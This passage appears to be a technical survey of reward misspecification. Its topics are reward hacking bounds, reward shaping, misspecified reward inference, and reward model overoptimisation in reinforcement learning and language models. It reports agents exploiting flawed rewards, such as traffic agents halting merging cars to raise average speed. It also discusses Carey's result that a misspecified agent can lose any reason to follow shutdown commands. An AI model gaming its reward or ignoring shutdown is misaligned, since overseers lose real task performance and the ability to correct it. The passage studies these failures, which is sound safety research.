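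Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a reward earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold is clear, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. Assuming a suitable correlation, the boat that ends at (3,5) is hacking its reward if the base policy is a skilled player at (4,2), but not if the base policy is a beginner at (2,1), even though the true reward fell late in training.

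The correlation leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Let $\hat\Delta$ and $\dot\Delta$ be the gains over the base policy in specified and true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Provided the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does,

$$\dot\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

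where $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the shares of discounted time that the two policies spend on each state and action. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from familiar behaviour. If the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 2 per cent there, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01. If the new policy spends half its time there, $\chi^2$ is about 24. A boat that circles a lagoon few players ever visit would have a very large value.

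To prove the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues standardize both rewards and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the specified one. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can change the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy has gained 1.8 standard deviations of specified reward. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the bound is −0.75, so the true reward may have fallen. The learning curve could be the same in both cases.

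Only $\hat\Delta$ can be calculated from the curve, and the calculation also requires the average and spread of the base policy's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate $\chi^2$ during training with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Their method doesn't require the true reward, but measuring $r$ requires it for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

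The bound can also fail to certify a good policy. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

Their training method maximises the specified reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They tested it in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment from Pan and colleagues, who had also measured correlations between specified and true rewards. They also tested it in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model trained on a reward learned from human preferences, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

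| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five environments, although the two rewards were positively correlated under every base policy. With the penalty, it rose above the base policy's in all five. The penalized results are for the best penalty strength in each environment, and a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have had to choose the strength some other way. The theory gives a recommended strength, but that calculation again requires $r$.

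Language model training commonly penalises changes in the probabilities of individual actions instead. This penalty can stay small even when the changes lead to very different outcomes. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method gives only a weak guarantee against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. They calculate that worst case directly, which gives

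$$\dot\Delta \;\ge\; r\hat\Delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat\Delta^2}.$$

In the example with $\chi^2 = 4$, the new bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.75 to about 0.92. In the paper's experiments, policies trained to maximise this bound had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method. But the user still has to assume a value for the correlation $r$. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.8 in the example, the bound would be about −0.08, and the same rise in specified reward would no longer rule out a fall in the true one.

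### Different curves from equally good rewards

A sound reward can also produce a learning curve that looks wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how a designer can add rewards for progress without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, with zero for states that end the episode. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

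$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Potential-based shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, the discounted potentials cancel except for the starting state's, so the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

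Potential-based shaping would have prevented the failure in Van Roy's three-state example. If the designer had given the intermediate state a positive potential, the agent would have received a bonus on entering and lost it on leaving, with a small penalty for each step it stayed. The points in CoastRunners do not have this form, because the boat earned them again on every lap of the lagoon.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers with certain kinds of partial knowledge about how the environment works.

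A designer who knows the environment fully has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) characterises all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies in a given environment. Besides shaping, the designer can lower the rewards of non-optimal actions by any amount. This may reorder the other policies, so it is harmless only if the agent reaches an optimal one. To preserve every preference between uncertain outcomes, the designer can only multiply the reward by a positive number, apply shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and make changes that the agent can never encounter. The discounted learning curve then keeps its shape, though its height and scale may change.

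However, many learning curves plot the plain sum of rewards, and shaping can completely change their shape. In the maze from Patterson and colleagues, the only reward is 1 at the exit, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If every state except the exit has a potential of −10, the agent earns an extra 0.1 for each step that stays in the maze and an extra 10 for the last step.

| Steps to the exit | Original reward, discounted | Original reward, plain sum | Shaped reward, discounted | Shaped reward, plain sum |
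|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 1 | 10.14 | 30.9 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1 | 10.61 | 15.9 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 1 | 10.86 | 12.5 |

As the agent learns to leave the maze faster, both discounted curves rise. The plain sum of the original reward stays flat, and the plain sum of the shaped reward falls by more than half. Someone who saw only that last curve might conclude that training had failed or that the reward was faulty, even though the agent was getting better at what its designer wanted.

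The agents behind these curves can behave identically at every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares a Q-learning agent that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its value estimates. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts. Almost all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates within a state, so both agents also choose each action with the same probability. In the maze, an agent that starts with estimates of 10 and learns from the shaped reward takes the same steps to the exit in every episode as one that starts with estimates of zero and learns from the original reward, provided both get the same random draws. Yet one curve of summed rewards falls while the other stays flat.

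## Does an agent that infers its reward from people notice that its model is wrong?

An agent that infers its reward from people can use their choices as evidence, which a learning curve leaves out. It can compare those choices with its model's predictions, and a large enough mismatch would show that the model is wrong. But a wrong model can match the choices perfectly, and an agent that relies on one still becomes more certain with every choice it observes.

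Bayesian reward inference begins with a set of candidate rewards, each described by weights $w$, and a prior probability for each. It also needs a *behavioural model*, which gives the probability that a person with weights $w$ would make the observed choices $D$. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(D \mid w')\,P(w')}.$$

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, so even if every candidate predicts the choices badly, the least bad one ends up with most of the probability.

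Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect*, worked out what happens as the data accumulate and no candidate is right. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate closest to the true source of the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q_w) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q_w(x)},$$

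where $P(x)$ is the true probability of observation $x$ and $Q_w(x)$ is the probability that candidate $w$ gives it. If several candidates tie for closest, the posterior concentrates on the group and may never settle on one of them. Otherwise the odds in favour of the closest candidate grow roughly exponentially with the number of observations, just as they would if it were true.

### A vase on the short route

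Suppose a person often walks between two rooms and can take either of two routes. One is 2 steps shorter but passes a fragile vase, and she takes it only 27 per cent of the time. A learner that models only travel time assumes that she takes the short route with probability $\sigma(2w)$, where $w$ is the reward for each step saved and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Solving $\sigma(2w) = 0.27$ gives

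$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.27}{0.73} \approx -0.5.$$

The learner wrongly concludes that she dislikes saving time. She values each step saved at 0.5 and the risk to the vase at −2, so the short route is worth 1 less to her than the long one, and $\sigma(-1)$ is also 0.27.

After 10,000 choices, the standard error of the learner's estimate is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 0.27 \times 0.73}$, or about 0.011. The estimate has the wrong sign and is 44 standard errors below zero. It predicts the share of short routes exactly, so no statistical test on these choices could reveal the error. An agent trained on the inferred reward would take the longest route it could find in any building, and its learning curve would rise as it found longer ones.

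If the data also include 10,000 choices from a house without a vase, where the same person takes the short route 73 per cent of the time, no single weight fits the choices from both houses.

| Choices observed | Share of short routes | Best-fitting weight | Standard error | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with a vase | 27% | −0.5 | 0.011 | 27% |
| 10,000 with a vase and 10,000 without | 27% and 73% | 0 | 0.007 | 50% in both houses |

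The prediction for each house is now wrong by 46 standard deviations, yet the standard error has shrunk, because it measures only how well the data separate one weight from another. The odds in favour of a weight of 0 over a weight of 0.1 are about $10^{43}$ to 1, although both are wrong. This follows from Berk's result, since a weight of 0 comes closest to the truth. Its divergence is 0.11 per choice, and more data will not reduce it.

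To find the misfit, the learner has to compare its predictions with the person's choices in each house separately. If it can't tell the houses apart and the choices arrive in random order, it sees only that the person takes the short route half the time, and a weight of 0 fits that perfectly. It needs something to sort the choices by, such as an address, a date or camera footage that happens to show the vase.

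The learner could also discover its error using only travel time. Suppose the vase stays in place but the short route now saves 6 steps. The person values the saving at 3 and the risk at −2, so she takes the short route 73 per cent of the time. The learner, with its weight of −0.5, predicts 5 per cent. Twenty such choices would be enough to show that the model is wrong, which another 10,000 of the original kind would not do.

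A good fit supports a model only to the extent that a wrong model would have fitted badly. Ten thousand repetitions of one choice give a very precise estimate of a single probability, but any model with one adjustable weight can match it. Choices made in different circumstances test whether the same weight fits them all.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

The vase learner had the wrong list of things a person might care about. Steinhardt and Evans explain in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning that a learner can also be wrong about what the person can do, what she knows or what she is planning. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk and not a drink.

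In one simulation, the error grows with the evidence. A woman has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 on any day, and she gets slightly less from finishing later. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, but she puts it off until the last possible day. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random mistakes. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the estimate jumps back to about where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of randomness. The other learner allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

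The first learner's noise setting accounted for the mismatch between its model and people's behaviour. A model that allows for random mistakes can explain any behaviour as random, but it then learns almost nothing from that behaviour.

Long-term plans make the fit even less informative. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her plan could be right every time, but small mistakes about how the plan works could easily bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Choosing between the models by predictive accuracy would then favour the one that gets her values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, here the one for the last day.

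More varied data would correct the vase learner, and it would expose the mistake about the boring task once a short cut to the goal appeared. It may not help with another of their examples, Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many situations, including hypothetical ones, so Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard methods would not recover his values even from unlimited data. People who judge that Bob is addicted draw on what they know about addiction, which is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary.

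### How large the error can be

If a behavioural model is slightly wrong, is the inferred reward also only slightly wrong? Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question for learners with unlimited data. Let $g$ be the rule that turns a person's true reward $\dot R$ into behaviour, and let $f$ be the rule that the learner assumes. The learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

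$$f(R_h) = g(\dot R),$$

so the behaviour it expects is exactly the behaviour it sees. The results therefore describe errors that leave no misfit at all.

Of the three most common behavioural models, the one that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification. A learner that assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely, infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, however, it can be wrong only about how random the person is. The third model assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and a learner that uses it can rank all policies correctly only if its sole error is in the size of the bonus.

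None of the three is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states. For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.99 can have a reward of 99.5 now or 100 one step later. The delayed reward is worth 99 to her, so she prefers the immediate one by 0.5. A learner knows that the later reward is 100 and estimates the strength of her preference correctly, but assumes a discount factor of 0.98. It values the delayed reward at 98, so it infers that the immediate one is worth 98.5. An agent that plans with this inferred reward and the correct discount factor will wait, although she prefers the immediate reward.

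The loss in this example is small, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate showed that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the error as a distance from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in environments where actions have no effect. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two rewards after standardisation. Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect.

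Small errors in observed behaviour can do even more damage. Two people who take the first of two routes 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but they rank the routes in opposite order. A learner that slightly misjudges the frequency can therefore infer the reverse of the true ranking. The distance scale does not account for the strength of preferences, so this counts as the largest possible error, although a nearly indifferent person would barely mind.

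These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could remove some of the counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

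Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this demonstrator by altering the behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

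Their positive result assumes that behaviour depends on the reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Loosely, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. If the condition holds with constant $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big].$$

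Here $\theta^*$ holds the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ holds the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour, and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model of that behaviour. The average is over the states the person visits. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion as the model improves.

Hong and colleagues tested this relationship in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. In the grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the pad's position from flights aimed at it. For one test, the researchers recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these flights, then changed the learner's model of the pilot in stages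 from near-perfect piloting towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model became more like the human pilots. None of their tests showed a small modelling error causing a very large error in the inferred reward.

The two pairs of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that the data identify a unique reward, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward. Their measures of error also differ. As Skalse and Abate point out, two rewards can have similar weights but rank every policy in opposite ways. The optimistic bounds can also be very loose. With four actions and rewards no larger than 1, if the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 400. A model that treated the person's choices as completely random would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

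Hong and colleagues' bound does not help an agent check whether its model is wrong. In the vase example, the fitted model has a divergence of zero from the person's choices, but the theorem uses the divergence at the *true* weights. With the true speed weight of 0.5, the time-only model predicts that she will take the short route 73 per cent of the time. She takes it 27 per cent of the time, which gives a divergence of about 0.46. If speed weights are limited to between −1 and 1, the theorem allows a squared error of up to 13, although the squared error could not exceed 4. This bound is useless, and the learner could not calculate it without already knowing the true weight. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their result when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward "without knowing it".

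### Misfit as an alarm

An agent can still look for signs that none of its candidates is right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a test for a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. The robot infers the person's reward weights from her orders and takes the action that seems best for her. It can do better than a robot that always obeys if its model is right and she sometimes makes mistakes. But if the model leaves out features she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse. Irrelevant extra features are much less harmful. They make the robot more obedient, and it still learns the right weights eventually.

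The test uses a property of robots that choose the weights under which the person's orders are most likely. After a single order, such a robot will obey if there are any weights at all that make the ordered action the best one. Orders that no weights can justify should be rare if the model contains all the relevant features. The test then works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for an initial period.
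2. For each of these orders, it works out which weights it would infer from that order alone and whether it would then have obeyed.
3. If the answer is yes almost every time, the robot starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise it concludes that features are probably missing and keeps obeying.

In simulations with ten actions and an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

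The test would never detect the vase learner's error as long as the person chooses between two routes. A positive weight on speed makes the short route best and a negative weight makes the long one best, so the learner can explain either choice. Now suppose there is a third route of medium length. Compared with the longest route, the medium one saves 2 steps and is worth 1 to the person, while the short one, with the vase, saves 4 steps and is worth 0. She therefore orders the robot to take the medium route. No weight on speed alone can make that route the best, so the robot would detect that its model was missing something.

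The method depends on how the robot estimates the weights. A fully Bayesian robot, which acts on its average estimate, may disobey even a justifiable first order because of its prior. This robot makes the best decisions when its model is correct, but Milli and colleagues could not find a comparably simple test for it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used the noise setting itself as the alarm. If a person demonstrates a movement $\xi$ with features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as the total distance from the table, their behavioural model is

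$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(\xi)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the cost of each feature. A large $\beta$ means that the person almost always picks the cheapest movement, and $\beta = 0$ means that she moves at random. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot infers it together with $\theta$. If $\beta$ comes out low for every candidate $\theta$, then none of them makes sense of what the person did. The length of $\theta$ has to stay fixed, because doubling the costs has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

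They illustrated the method with a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered only three features: movement efficiency and the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. From a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it inferred the right costs and the highest $\beta$. A real person's demonstration of the same preference was less precise, and the robot inferred the right costs with a lower $\beta$. It then received a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among its features. The posterior spread almost evenly over the candidate costs, at the lowest values of $\beta$.

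The robot can respond to a low $\beta$ by asking the person what she meant or by ignoring the correction. Asking is safer when the person was trying to protect something the robot doesn't know about.

The method gives a mixed result on the vase example. With data only from the house with the vase, the learner wrongly infers that the person dislikes speed, with $\beta = 0.5$. With data only from the other house, it correctly infers that she likes speed, but $\beta$ is again 0.5, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the right inference from the wrong one. With data from both houses, $\beta$ falls to zero even if the learner can't tell the houses apart, which signals that the model is wrong. But $\beta$ would also fall to zero for a person who didn't care which route she took.

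Bobu and colleagues describe this blind spot themselves. A person may want something the robot cannot represent, while each of her corrections still looks like a slightly noisy version of something it can. They expect this to happen more often as the set of candidate rewards grows, and say the robot will then need much more input, preferably diverse, to detect that no candidate explains all of it. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to give robots more features, because a richer model is less likely to leave out what matters, but any omission is harder to detect.

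Another way to detect a bad model is to compare it with a rival. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), the economist Cuimin Ba studies people who keep their current model until a competing one explains the data better by a set margin. Ba finds that a wrong model can persist forever, even when the competitor is correct and the data are unlimited. The wrong model persists more easily if it accurately predicts the outcomes people see when they act on it, and if their prior is concentrated on the beliefs that make those predictions. A simple wrong model with a concentrated prior can even be harder to replace than a correct one. In one of Ba's applications, overconfidence in one's own ability persists more easily than underconfidence.

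In the house with the vase, a model that includes the vase predicts the choices no better than the time-only model, so the learner never has a reason to switch. With equal numbers of choices from both houses, the model with the vase, which is correct, gains about 0.11 in log-likelihood per choice over the time-only model. It would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 40 choices, but only if the learner was already considering it.

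An agent's actions can also keep it from seeing evidence that its model is wrong. Suppose a household robot always takes the long way round. Owners with vases are happy with this and keep the robot, while owners without vases return it before it has recorded many choices. The robot would then keep learning almost entirely from houses where its wrong model fits.

### What misplaced certainty costs

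An agent that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot knows that its estimate of what people want may be wrong. It can have an incentive to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence about whether its plan was good. The same reasoning applies more broadly in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), where a person knows the reward and an agent tries to learn it from her while helping her.

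*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this incentive can disappear when the model is wrong. In Carey's scenarios, a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards leaves the agent with no reason to follow a shutdown command. If shutting down is not the best action under any reward the agent considers possible, the command cannot change its plan.

Even a command that counts as evidence may have almost no effect on an agent that has seen a lot of data. Suppose that after 10,000 choices the person tells the vase learner to take the short route in a house without a vase. If the learner treats this as one more choice, its estimate moves only from −0.4973 to about −0.4971. Its model already gives her a 27 per cent chance of picking the short route, so the instruction is consistent with ordinary noise. It would take thousands of such instructions to change the sign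 of the estimate.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw that such agents treat shutdown as evidence, citing Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other. They disagree less in their practical advice. Milli and colleagues want robots to decide for themselves in the long run, but to err on the side of obedience while their models may be wrong. Carey would prefer systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, instead of relying on an entire prior and set of rewards being correct. That seems the safer basis for a shutdown mechanism, because the vase learner shows that an agent can be sure of its model for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways to guarantee this.

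### A learned reward with almost no error

Designers can avoid some of these problems by checking the learned reward directly. They can hold back some of the human judgements and measure the reward model's average error on them. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* why even a very low error may not be enough. The error is averaged over the behaviour in the data, but training moves the agent towards whatever behaviour the learned reward scores highest. The agent can therefore have high regret, again measured in true reward, despite the low error, which they call an *error-regret mismatch*.

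Suppose 999 of every 1,000 examples in the data show an ordinary route with a true reward of 0.9, and one shows a harmful route with a true reward of 0. The learned reward scores the ordinary route correctly but gives the harmful one a 1. Its average error is 0.001, and would be about the same on a held-out sample from the same source. An agent that optimises this reward takes the harmful route every time. Its learned reward rises from about 0.9 to 1, while its true reward falls from about 0.9 to 0.

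An average error below 0.0009 guarantees that the agent chooses the ordinary route, because the learned reward has to be wrong by at least 0.9 on one example in 1,000 to rank the harmful route higher. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that when the data cover every possible situation, a sufficiently small error ensures low regret. They also prove that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which the regret can still be high. If the harmful route appeared once in a million examples, for instance, the average error would have to be below 0.0000009.

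They found that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. In the example, if the penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour in the data, the agent still takes the harmful route more than half the time when $\lambda$ is below about 0.0145. If the harmful route is a thousand times rarer, the average error it causes is a thousand times smaller, but the divergence needed to take it every time only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. The $\chi^2$ measure that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend rises from 999 to about a million, so it responds much more strongly to behaviour that the human judgements hardly covered.

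## What do training curves look like when the reward is wrong?

Researchers can define a true reward in a simulation, train an agent on a different one and record both. Pan and colleagues did this with their nine misspecified rewards in four environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. For each reward they trained many agents, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether larger agents ended up with less true reward, and whether their behaviour changed suddenly at some size.

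| Environment | Error in the specified reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health costs penalised too lightly | No | No |
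| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of total cost | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden change came at a highway merge, where the agent controlled cars joining from a slip road and earned reward for the average speed of all traffic. Smaller agents let their cars join, which slowed the others slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which can raise the average speed. If 20 highway cars and one joining car all drive at 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If the joining car stays stopped and the others speed up to 30, the average is 28.6.

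In the pandemic simulation, larger agents tightened restrictions before many people were in intensive care. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging, and the reward didn't account for that. The insulin agents got worse gradually. Larger ones reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall even after counting a saving of $1,350 for each avoided emergency visit.

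These sudden changes appear between agents of different sizes, so a large traffic agent may have learned gradually, or very early in training, to stop its cars.

Only one experiment varied the length of training. In Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive and flying smoothly, and the specified reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. The two rewards agreed at first, but further training raised the specified reward and lowered the true one. This appears to be the reward that the table lists as harmless, presumably because the table records the effect of model size. A reward can therefore look harmless when models of different sizes are compared, even if the true reward falls as a single model trains.

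Two other experiments produced worse agents with about the same specified reward, so the final height of the learning curve for that reward would not have shown which agents were worse. Giving traffic agents more precise control over acceleration barely changed their specified reward but lowered their true reward. Giving pandemic agents more infection tests also left their specified reward about the same and slightly lowered their true reward.

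The two rewards were usually well correlated, even in cases that went wrong. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes in the first 1 per cent of training and again when the specified reward was highest. It was lower at the later point but still high, and it was negative only when average speed replaced commuting time at the merge. These correlations compare episodes under a single policy, which may explain why a high correlation was so little guarantee against failure. If heavy traffic lowers both rewards on some days, they will be correlated across days even if changing the policy would raise one and lower the other.

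### A rise followed by a fall

Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between responses. Measuring the true reward throughout training would require many new human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Its scores served as the true reward, and it also labelled the pairs of responses used to fit smaller reward models, which supplied the specified reward.

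During training the specified reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one. Gao and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward closely fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The true reward is back at its starting level when $d$ reaches $e\,d^*$, about 2.7 times as far from the original model. The formula fits poorly very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

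The specified reward eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$. Without a penalty for divergence, $d$ itself grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A learning curve from such a run would therefore keep climbing steadily, with no bend where true reward peaked or where it had lost all its gains.

Random scoring errors alone would not produce this fall. Suppose the specified reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, so the true reward rises, on average, by half as much as the specified reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models must have had errors of another kind, or noise with a different distribution.

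Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave higher true rewards. The size of the model being trained mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results suggest. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence in both. The larger model gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model more. The results may differ because a small traffic agent might be unable to find the harmful strategy, while both language models could already write the kinds of response that the reward model overrated.

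The same curve appears in methods that fit a language model directly to human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with human-written ones, and treated the models' win rate as the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest precedent to its own work on how much optimisation a reward model can withstand.

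### Other shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The paper studies selection instead of training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

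All four shapes can occur with exactly the same specified reward. Rescale the scores so that a single response is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ responses then scores $n/(n+1)$ on average, whatever the responses are really worth. The table gives the average true reward under four assumptions about how quality depends on the score:

- *Steady gain:* quality equals the score.
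- *Gain, then loss:* quality equals the score up to 0.95, but responses above that are worthless.
- *Loss, then gain:* responses below 0.5 or above 0.95 are worth 1, and the rest are worthless.
- *Decline:* quality is 1 minus the score.

| $n$ | Specified reward | Steady gain | Gain, then loss | Loss, then gain | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
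| 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

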